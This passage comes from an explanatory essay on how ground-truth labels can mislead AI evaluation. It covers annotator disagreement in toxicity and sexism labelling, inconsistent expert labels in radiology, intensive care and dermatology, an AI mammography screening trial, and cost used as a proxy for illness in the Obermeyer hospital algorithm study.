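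The data also have problems. Four annotators are very few for estimating how much people differ. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. No one labeled the same item twice from scratch. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label under two rules and treated the scores as repeated trials, which is a poor measure of momentary noise. They acknowledge that two annotators may agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both statements. They also acknowledge that most tasks are probably a mixture, and a mixture is the best description of VariErr.

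### How majority vote treats a minority

Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a platform removes, shows what is at stake, though a similar problem arises when people rank a chatbot's answers. Suppose 20% of users reliably find a comment toxic and the other 80% reliably do not. Nobody is confused or careless. The platform asks five users chosen at random and keeps the majority label. The probability that at least three of them find the comment toxic is

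10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058

So the panel calls the comment toxic about 6% of the time. A more generous budget makes this rarer still.

| Annotators | Chance that the majority label is "toxic" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 11 | 1% |
| 21 | 0.1% |

Taking the majority vote of three radiologists cut a 20% error rate to 10%. With the comment, the same vote cuts a view held by a fifth of the audience from 20% to 10% of the labels. The arithmetic is the same whether the 20% are mistaken or merely outnumbered, so the developer has to know which they are.

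Leaving the comment up may still be the right decision, since the platform must either keep or remove it and most users don't object. But the dataset now gives the comment the same "not toxic" label as one that nobody objects to, and a model that predicts this label is scored as fully correct. If most of the 20% belong to a group that the comment attacks, the platform might have wanted to give their view more weight. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that majority vote settles such conflicts implicitly and overrides minority groups. A developer who keeps the separate votes can decide deliberately how to weigh them, and can also train a model on the spread of labels.

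### How disagreement changes the scores

The effect on test scores can be large. In 2021, the best models for detecting toxic comments had a ROC AUC of about 0.95, which is the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if each annotator's settled opinion counted as correct for that annotator.

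Gordon and colleagues first had to separate annotators' settled opinions from slips. In about 100,000 cases in their dataset of 1.8 million comments, an annotator had labelled the same comment again. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers to the same comment will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). On comments that split annotators roughly 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives a *p* of about 18%. They used these rates to estimate how many dissenting labels were slips and removed them.

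A hypothetical model that always gives the majority's answer is perfect by definition on the usual test. Measured against the settled opinions of individual annotators, the model's ROC AUC fell to 0.73, and it identified only about half of the "toxic" judgements. A popular real model's ROC AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73. On other tasks, the hypothetical model kept an accuracy of 99.7% for choosing the right meaning of a word and 91% for recognizing objects in photographs.

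These figures are rough. Another way of estimating the slips gave 0.81 instead of 0.73, and in a check on comments that people had labelled at least three times, the method removed only part of the distortion. The ceiling comes from the labels, so it applies to any model that gives everyone the same answer, including models better than those available when the result came out five years ago.

Newer models still have trouble where people disagree. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. The three split on 34.1% of them. Bazaid and Zubiaga then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models that they had trained on the majority labels. The models disagreed with the majority label on 30–45% of the split comments and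 9–23% of the unanimous ones. A randomly chosen annotator also disagrees with the majority on a third of the split comments, so much of what counts as model error there is ordinary human disagreement.

Other errors were harder to excuse this way. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 35 comments giving religious advice on women's modesty, including one telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. The majority of annotators had judged these comments not sexist, unanimously in 23 cases, and the smaller models had classified them correctly. The smaller models instead missed sexist comments, such as one declaring that a wife's duty is obedience. Yet on a standard score from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Terra reached 0.80 and the better of the smaller models 0.77. A platform that compared only the scores would not learn that one model tends to flag religious discussion and the other to miss subtler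 sexism.

GPT-5.6 Terra may have been right about the modesty comments and the annotators wrong. Each panel had two men and one woman, all between 20 and 31, so a unanimous label is the view of three young people from one country. Bazaid and Zubiaga do not claim to settle who was right, and more votes from similar people would not settle it either.

### Is it just careless labelling?

Calling a disagreement "subjective" can excuse a developer's vague instructions or an annotator's haste. Raumanns and colleagues cite a classification that lists sloppy work, ambiguity and missing information as causes of disagreement, alongside real differences in outlook. So it is fair to ask how much disagreement would remain if the labelling were more careful.

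The Arabic study gives some idea of how much disagreement is due to lapses. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid clear-cut comments among the others, and the annotators labelled 98.3% of them correctly on average. They also had annotators label 96 comments a second time. People repeated their own answer in 93.4% of cases, so two answers from one person differed 6.6% of the time. With yes-or-no labels, three answers will include a disagreement 1.5 times as often as two. If the annotators had shared one standard and differed only through lapses, they would therefore have split on about 10% of the comments, rather than the 34% they actually split on.

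This estimate is based on few repeats, and some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers. Repeats also would not reveal whether an annotator had misunderstood the instructions. The answers to the clear-cut comments make a serious misunderstanding unlikely, but they do not show how annotators handled the borderline cases.

In VariErr, a second look removed a lot of disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for several annotators.

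| Labels kept | Agreement (alpha) | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those the annotator still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those most of the other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The annotators gave 878 different labels across the 500 items. On review, 129 of these labels no longer had the support of anyone who had given them. Treating all the original variation as legitimate would have preserved this serious amount of error. Yet many items still had more than one label after annotators withdrew their mistakes. The sample exaggerates both the error and the remaining disagreement, because the researchers drew it from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The annotators had also read one another's reasons by the time of the review, so some may have given way to a colleague without having made a mistake.

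Better instructions can have an even larger effect. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) compared three groups that labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. The group with detailed guidelines reached a kappa of 0.78. The group with only a short definition reached 0.15, about as low as the third group, whose members said whether they personally found each post hateful. A developer who sees a kappa of 0.15 should therefore check the instructions before concluding that people have irreconcilable values.

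The detailed guidelines may not have made the labels truer. Aroyo and Welty argue that such guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force annotators into choices they may not believe in. They cite a 2002 dataset whose guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed. One sentence describes Monica Lewinsky as having come somewhere to escape the chaos in the nation's capital. Annotators who follow the guidelines will all label her as located in the capital, although most readers would say she has left it.

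Sometimes annotators disagree because of how the categories are set up. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied sentences from commercial documents, which experts wanted to sort by the main reason each gave for buying a product, such as efficiency, user experience or safety. The researchers split the categories into nine yes-or-no questions and found that the unstable answers were concentrated in a few of them, which suggests that rewording those would help. But nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. If a machine is both cheaper and safer, an annotator who picks "efficiency" and one who picks "safety" are both right, and they disagree because the form allows only one answer.

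A platform may still have good reasons to impose a single standard. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends that moderation systems use well-defined rules, drawn partly from local hate speech law, and discourage personal judgement. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) says that a program that sorts messages into "hate speech" and "not hate speech" needs consistent labels, and that many messages are clear cases anyway. A user whose post is removed can also contest a published rule more easily than an unknown annotator's taste. Once there is a rule, annotators can simply be wrong, because they are judging whether a comment breaks the rule, not whether it is offensive.

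Rules leave some room for judgement, even for the people who enforce them. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of experienced moderators on a popular Reddit forum. When two moderators reviewed the same comment, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.46, and they disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

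## Can experts supply an objective standard?

Expert labels ought to work well in medicine. Whether a breast lump is cancerous doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the people who label medical scans have spent years learning to tell. Doctors who disagree can often check with a laboratory test, which moderators who disagree about a Reddit comment cannot do. Bad medical labels also do serious damage, because a program trained on them may miss a tumour, and the patient may be sent home untreated.

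### Three standards for one diagnosis

Suppose a radiologist looks at a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), sees a pale patch and calls it benign. The cheapest way to label the image is to store that opinion, which may reflect the radiologist's bad habits. For more money, the developer can add two colleagues and store the panel's answer, reached by vote or discussion. This catches one reader's mistakes, but all three see the same image and will all miss a cancer that doesn't show up in it. The slowest way is to wait for evidence that doesn't depend on the image. A pathologist can examine a biopsy (a sample of the tissue) under a microscope, or the hospital can check two years later whether the woman has developed cancer.

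Later facts are hard to collect. Doctors don't usually biopsy a breast that looks healthy, and patients move away during follow-up. For some questions, no later fact will settle the answer. A radiologist who estimates a child's "bone age" by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in an atlas will never learn the true answer. The developer then has to use the best method available, and *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) observes that professional opinion and practice determine which method that is.

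### Five tools in one hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes what happened when a group of radiologists examined what the accuracy figures for AI tools were based on. The researchers spent 11 months in 2019 at a large US hospital they call Urbanside, where they observed 31 meetings about AI tools and followed five tools from the published claims to trials in the hospital. Most of the scores below are ROC AUCs, where 1 is perfect. The brain tool's scores measure how well its outlines overlap with an expert's.

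| Tool's task | Developers' ground truth | Published score | Hospital's ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline brain tumours | One of four experts, with a neuroradiologist's approval | 0.79 to 0.91 | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimate bone age | Average of three radiologists | 0.99 | Average of two radiologists |
| Flag urgent chest X-rays | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Consensus of two radiologists |
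| Find cancer on mammograms | Biopsy | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist |
| Classify lumps on breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist |

None of the tools met expectations. The brain tool's outline included half the patient's scalp and left out important parts of the tumour. The radiologists then looked at one of their own ground-truth outlines and found that it was patchy too. It was acceptable under the department's protocol, which led one of them to wonder whether the protocol was any good. For the bone-age tool, they suspected that the developers had followed different standards from those Urbanside's radiologists had learned.

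The mammography tool outperformed radiologists by 0.11 in the published comparison, but the radiologists worked without the patients' earlier scans. Ignoring those scans in a clinic would count as malpractice. The developers left them out so that people and software would have the same information.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing experts' "know-what" from their "know-how". Know-what is the answer an expert records, such as "benign". Know-how is what the expert does to reach an answer worth acting on. A radiologist who is unsure about a lump compares it with last year's scan, reads the patient's history, orders an ultrasound or calls a colleague. The dataset contains only the final label. A tool trained on such labels does not learn the radiologist's method, and testing it against the same kind of label cannot show what is missing.

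This explains some of the failures better than others. Half a scalp is wrong by anyone's standard, and the more likely cause is that the brain tool's developers trained it on cleaner images than a working hospital produces. A program's method also matters less when its answers can be checked against later facts. For example, a program that correctly identifies which lumps are cancerous doesn't need to reason like a radiologist.

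Only the two breast tools stalled, although they had the best ground truth of the five. Urbanside mostly compared them with one radiologist's opinion, so when the tool and the radiologist disagreed, the managers couldn't tell which was wrong. One manager noted that it would take at least a year of follow-up to find out. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the results of these trials in words rather than scores, so it is hard to judge how badly any of the tools did.

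The hospital kept exploring the other three tools, even though nobody had established how accurate they were. The chest tool only changes the order in which radiologists read the X-rays. If it wrongly marks a scan as urgent, a radiologist reads it early and another patient waits a little longer. As for the brain tool, one manager considered the existing way of measuring tumours so "horrible" that almost anything would be better.

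### Eleven consultants and sixty records

The Urbanside radiologists suspected that their opinions varied but didn't know by how much. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues measured this kind of variation in intensive care in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023). Eleven consultants (senior doctors) at a Glasgow hospital graded the same 60 records from A, for a stable patient, to E, for a severely unstable one. Each record contained six numbers for a single hour: heart rate, blood pressure, two oxygen readings, and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation.

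The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and the other half from the last hour before a patient died.

| Grades compared | Kappa for the whole group |
|---|---|
| Consultants, Glasgow records | 0.38 |
| Models, all Swiss records | 0.24 |
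| Models, patients who left alive | 0.17 |
| Models, patients who died | 0.27 |

The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255. The best pair reached 0.48, and the worst agreed no more often than by chance.

Two of the consultants show how this can happen without carelessness. One gave the middle grade, C, to 2 of the 60 records and the worst grade, E, to 6. The other gave C to 22 records and E to only 1. Each was consistent enough for a model to imitate well, but the kappa between the two models was only 0.27. A company could hire either doctor and truthfully advertise that a senior specialist had labelled its data, but its product would differ depending on which one it hired.

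Pooling the consultants' opinions did not solve the problem. A model trained on the majority grade of all 11 gave the correct result for about 25% of the Swiss records. When the researchers took the majority among only those consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well, the figure rose to about 44%. They recommend screening annotators this way. But a doctor who based every grade only on the dose of one drug would be very easy to imitate, so the screening selects for consistency, which is not the same as good judgement.

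The test was also a little unfair to the doctors. They had graded how ill each patient was, but the researchers counted a model as correct only if it gave an A to a patient about to leave or an E to a patient about to die. A B may be a sensible grade for a patient about to move to an ordinary ward.

The low agreement between models isn't all due to the consultants either. Sixty records are very few to train on, so two models of the same doctor might also have differed if trained on different records. Kappa, as the researchers calculated it, treats a disagreement between A and B as being as serious as one between A and E. When they used five hours of readings for each patient and counted an average grade of D or worse as a prediction of death, the models' average kappa for patients who died rose to 0.59.

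Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that there may be no "super expert" whose judgement a developer can adopt. Their evidence is weak, since the data were anonymous and they didn't know which consultants were the most senior. Other work suggests that experience helps. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, a study of skin softened by moisture around a wound, agreement between raters rose with relevant training and self-confidence. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a test of 652 physicians in which an AI model did better than the less experienced clinicians but worse than the expert dermatologists. A specialist's label is usually worth paying for, but it can still be wrong.

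### Keeping the doubt in the diagnosis

If experts disagree, developers can keep the disagreement in the test instead of settling it by vote. The preprint *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) did this for photographs of skin conditions. Dermatologists had chosen possible diagnoses for each case from 419 conditions and listed the most likely first.

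In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Only four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, but they tended to put it higher. The standard method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. If conditions that tie for a place each get full points for it, the totals are:

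haemangioma: 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5

melanoma: 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 ≈ 3.3

The usual test stores "haemangioma" as the answer and discards the totals. A program that warns of melanoma is then simply wrong.

Stutz and colleagues treat such totals as a rough estimate. They turn the dermatologists' lists into a share for each condition, which they call its plausibility, so that the shares add up to 100%. They then generate 1,000 different sets of shares that also fit the lists. The less they trust the dermatologists, the more the sets vary. Haemangioma has the largest share in some sets and melanoma in others. The researchers score the model against the top condition in each set and average the results.

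They tried this on two models that each offered three possible diagnoses. Both models included haemangioma, so both would pass the usual test. But a patient with a suspicious spot would also want melanoma on the list. The model that left it out scored 0.70 or 0.52, depending on the statistical method, while the one that included it scored at least 0.99.

At least a quarter of all the cases had a seriously uncertain top diagnosis. One model's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of shares. The standard single figure typically overstated performance and did not show this range. When the researchers also required models to get the second and third most likely conditions right, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the models changed.

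Like a majority vote, these adjustments cannot reveal a mistake that all the dermatologists share. They also do not produce a single corrected accuracy figure, because the researchers had no measurement of how far to trust the dermatologists and tried a range of settings instead. Two dermatologists reviewed some of the most disputed cases for the researchers and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to mistakes. More opinions about the same photographs would therefore not have helped much, but a biopsy might have.

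Hiding experts' doubt can also make a program less reliable than intended. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) examines programs that return a list of possible skin conditions, meant to be long enough to contain the right one 72% of the time. When developers set the length using voted diagnoses, the lists fell short of that target by an average of 10%, measured against the dermatologists' own opinions.

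Another way to get cleaner labels is to drop the difficult cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) starts with 716 cases in which patients had photographed their own skin. It keeps only the 318 (44%) in which all three dermatologists considered the photographs good enough to assess. This is reasonable for comparing doctors with software, but the results don't cover the other 398 cases, in which patients also wanted to know what was wrong with their skin.

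If the doubtful cases stay in the test, even a specialist may score badly. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an expert can almost never score highly unless the ground truth is highly certain. Suppose dermatologists split 60 to 40 between two diagnoses for a certain kind of rash. If one dermatologist supplies the label and another takes the test, they will match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A coin toss would match with probability 0.50, so a model that is as accurate as a dermatologist on these cases is barely better than chance.

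### A reference image with a hidden history

Ground truth in medicine can mislead even when it doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) examines tests that use an MRI image as the ground truth. MRI scans are slow, so researchers want algorithms that build a good image from fewer measurements. To test one, they take a full set of measurements, delete most of them, and compare the image the algorithm builds from the rest with the image from the full set.

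Raw measurements are scarce, so researchers often download finished pictures and calculate the measurements from them. But many scanners add zeros around the edge of the real measurements to enlarge the picture, so the calculated set has real measurements in the middle and artificial ones around them. Because researchers usually delete fewer measurements near the middle, they remove mostly artificial ones. In one set-up, a test that appeared to keep 17% of the measurements actually kept 38% of the real ones.

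This made the task much easier. With a common amount of padding, the measured error of three algorithms fell by 26% to 42%, although the algorithms were no better. Compressing the pictures as JPEGs had a similar effect. In one example, the error fell by 30% with no visible improvement. The reference picture had gone through the same processing as the algorithm's input, so comparing the two couldn't expose the problem.

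Högberg and colleagues cite this work for their 47% fall in performance. But the headline figure from Shimron and colleagues is that hidden processing made test results look up to 48% better than they should have. They did also find that algorithms trained on processed data built worse pictures from unprocessed data, but the 48% doesn't measure how much worse a patient's scan would be.

### Waiting for the cancer to appear

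A trial in Sweden offers the strongest reply to these doubts, because its result didn't depend on radiologists agreeing about an image. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, Lund University explains, software marked suspicious spots and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The trial therefore compared two ways of organizing radiologists' work.

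The researchers counted both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, meaning those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. If the software and the radiologists missed the same cancers, this count would still include many of them. The standard of truth is whether a woman turned out to have cancer, which is far better than whether the software agreed with a radiologist.

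*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates of interval cancer as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12% difference may be due to chance, but the result is enough to show that the AI group did not do appreciably worse. Screening with AI also did not raise more false alarms. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

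Even this standard involves some expert judgement. A pathologist has to decide whether the tissue in a biopsy is cancerous, and Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists' agreement on abnormal breast growths had a kappa of only 0.34. Those growths included borderline cases, and pathologists probably agree more often about an obvious cancer. The two-year limit is imperfect too. A fast-growing tumour that started after the mammogram counts as one that screening missed, while a slow one that everyone overlooked may not appear in the figures.

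A more difficult question is whether all the cancers needed finding. The published rates and percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later in the AI group. Because the researchers assigned the women at random, the two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. Yet the AI group ended up with about 65 more known cases. Chance may account for some of these. The rest presumably match cancers in the other group that nobody has found yet.

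Some of those undiscovered cancers will grow, and finding them early could save lives. Others may grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else without ever knowing she had cancer. Treating such a cancer exposes her to surgery or drugs for no benefit, but the trial counts finding it as a success. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's result to 273 out of 355, or 77%, and remove more than half of its advantage.

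That is an extreme assumption, and the true number could be much smaller. To estimate it, researchers would have to follow both groups for many more years and compare the numbers of advanced cancers and deaths. They might then learn how many of the extra cancers were harmless, but they still couldn't tell an individual woman whether hers was one of them.

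## What goes wrong when a convenient outcome stands in for the real one?

The researchers in the Swedish trial could wait and count cancers. Most organizations that act on predictions can't measure what they care about so directly, so they use something already in their records, such as a bill, a missed appointment or an exam result. Such a record looks more objective than a radiologist's opinion because, for example, any two clerks who add up a hospital bill should get the same total.

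That makes the bill reliable, but not necessarily valid. A $5,000 bill correctly records that a patient received $5,000 worth of care. It shows how ill the patient was only if equally ill people receive about the same care.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the construct and Y for the proxy. Suppose a health insurer wants to give extra nursing support to its sickest members. Y* is their need for care, and Y is what they will spend on care next year. If R is a model's prediction, and all three are in dollars, then

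R − Y* = (R − Y) + (Y − Y*)

The first bracket is the model's error in predicting spending, which a better algorithm or more data can reduce. The second is the gap between spending and need, which neither can reduce. The usual test compares the prediction, R, with actual spending, Y, so it measures only the first bracket. If the model predicts spending perfectly, the first bracket is zero, and the model's error about need is exactly the gap between spending and need.

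Suppose that each illness costs $1,000 a year to treat properly. One group of members gets all of this care, while another gets only $700 worth per illness, perhaps because its members live far from a clinic or can't take time off work. The insurer offers support to anyone whose care will cost at least $5,000 a year, and its model predicts that cost perfectly.

| Illnesses | Spending, first group | Spending, second group |
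|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4,000 | $2,800 |
| 5 | **$5,000** | $3,500 |
| 7 | **$7,000** | $4,900 |
| 8 | **$8,000** | **$5,600** |

The figures in bold meet the threshold for support. A member of the first group with five illnesses gets support, but a member of the second group with seven misses the threshold by $100 and would need an eighth to qualify.

A gap between the convenient outcome and the real one does harm mainly when it is larger for some kinds of people than for others. If every member received only $700 of care per illness, an insurer with a fixed number of places would still choose the same people, because their ranking would not change.

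Spending can also be the right target, as when an insurer setting its prices needs to know what its members will cost. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) makes this point about actuarial forecasts, and adds that the same forecast may be the wrong way to decide who would benefit from more care.

Whether a proxy is good enough can depend on where people use it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that uses a person's recorded use of homelessness services as a proxy for homelessness. The label misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas, but the researchers expect it to catch most cases because the large majority of homeless people in the county go to a shelter or similar service at some point, especially in winter. They count service use over 12 months so that the period always includes a winter. In a warmer place, where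 people can sleep outside all year, the same label would miss many more.

### Spending as a proxy for illness

A problem like the insurer's arose in American hospitals. Many health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses more of a nurse's time and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to rank their patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used algorithms at a large academic hospital. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of whom had health insurance.

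The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill.

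| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the automatic cut-off | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Spending the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, but at the cut-off the Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

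The two results are consistent because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Their average cost was still higher ($8,442 a year, against $7,540) because they had more illnesses (1.9 active conditions, against 1.2). A manager who looked only at average spending might have concluded that Black patients were getting more than their share of care.

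Obermeyer and colleagues don't establish why spending differed, but they suggest transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. In the hospital's data, a larger share of Black patients' spending went on emergency visits and dialysis, and a smaller share on specialists and surgery, as one would expect if they often got care late.

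The researchers then simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, and continued until the next two candidates were equally ill. The proportion of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's summary calls this the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which is easily misread as meaning that 46.5% of Black patients would get a place.

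The simulation also used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance. The 46.5% therefore shows how far the selection was from one based on illness, and a real algorithm with a better target would probably not reach that figure.

### Changing the target

To see what a real algorithm could achieve, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, differing only in the label, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table gives the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

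| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group, while the group's share of avoidable costs fell only from 18.7% to 18.2%. Total costs were the best label only for predicting total costs. A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent expensive emergencies would have done almost as well choosing patients by their health as by their total costs, and better still using avoidable costs as the label.

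The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data, which covered about 3.7 million insured patients. In total, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

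This is a large improvement for a change to one variable, but some of it was predictable, because the new label was partly a prediction of health and the researchers tested it by counting illnesses. That count is also a proxy. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organizations that use such algorithms, acknowledge that a patient has to see a doctor before anyone can diagnose a chronic illness. If Black patients find it harder to see a doctor, some of their illnesses are missing from both the new label and the test, and the remaining gap is larger than 7,758.

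The programme is meant to help the patients who would benefit most from it. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, so need is also a stand-in for benefit. The assumption is plausible, but a patient with two badly controlled conditions might gain more from a nurse's attention than a patient with six stable conditions.

### What hospitals and insurers did next

The 84% reduction came from a test on the manufacturer's data. The 2019 paper reports a plan to build the improvement into a future version of the product, but that plan isn't evidence that hospitals now use it.

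On the day the study came out, New York's health commissioner and superintendent of financial services wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which sold the algorithm as Impact Pro, and told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." This was true, and the researchers had said the algorithm was biased because it was designed to predict cost.

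Obermeyer later worked with several other insurers that used similar algorithms. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, he said that those predicting costs were all biased and that the same fixes had worked or could be expected to work, but he gave no figures. He also said that most of the organizations had no list of the algorithms they used, so nobody could have checked them all.

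Some health systems still choose patients by predicted cost. UCLA Health's *Evaluation of MA Proactive Care Program Using Cost Prediction Model* describes a scheme that began in December 2024 for patients on Medicare Advantage, a private form of the public insurance for older Americans. Each month, a model selects the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs. Staff contact 250 of them, chosen at random, and the rest normally wait ten months. UCLA's stated goal is to reduce patients' use of care, and cost is a closer proxy for that than for illness. The random assignment should show whether the programme helps the patients the model selects, but not whether sicker patients with lower predicted costs would have gained more, because none of them are in the trial.

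High spending is not always a good guide even to later spending. *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims* (2025), a commentary based on 13.1 million people with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, reports that the spending of the most expensive patients fell by 41.6% in 2019. Presumably many had an unusually bad year and then returned to normal. Spending nearly doubled among patients the commentary classed as "rising-risk". It recommends that programmes focus on this second group, though the aim is still to contain costs.

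### Five ways a label can mislead

Spending understated how ill some patients were, but a label can also mislead because of what the organization did earlier. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish these two problems with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

In the diagram, X is the information on record about a person. It influences both the model's prediction and the human decision. Z is what a doctor or social worker notices but the model never receives, such as a patient's confusion on the phone, so it influences only the human decision. The human and the model together produce a decision, D. Arrows run from D to both Y* and Y because a decision can change the outcome. For example, regular visits from a nurse may improve a patient's health and add to the bill. Lines with no fixed direction link X and Z to the outcomes, because smoking can cause a disease, but a disease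 can also cause an abnormal test result. The way someone measures Y* links it to Y.

All five problems can occur when decisions affect outcomes. If the decision can't affect the answer, as when people guess how many jellybeans are in a jar, the arrow from D disappears and only measurement error remains.

| Source of bias | What goes wrong | Example from a care programme |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Y differs systematically from Y* | Spending understates illness in patients who get less care |
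| Intervention effects | An earlier decision changed the outcome | A nurse kept a frail patient out of hospital, so similar patients look low-risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only for the decision that someone actually took | Nobody knows how the frail patient would have done without the nurse |
| Selection bias | Earlier decisions favoured some kinds of people | Most of the patients who got a nurse came from one neighbourhood |
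| Confounding | Something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome | Doctors enrolled patients who seemed lonely, and lonely patients tend to do worse |

These problems need different remedies. Replacing spending with a count of illnesses helps with the first but leaves the other four. Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider the second, since the programme might have improved the health of the patients it enrolled and distorted the comparison. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. In criminal justice, where an arrest often serves as a proxy for a crime, several of these problems usually occur together.

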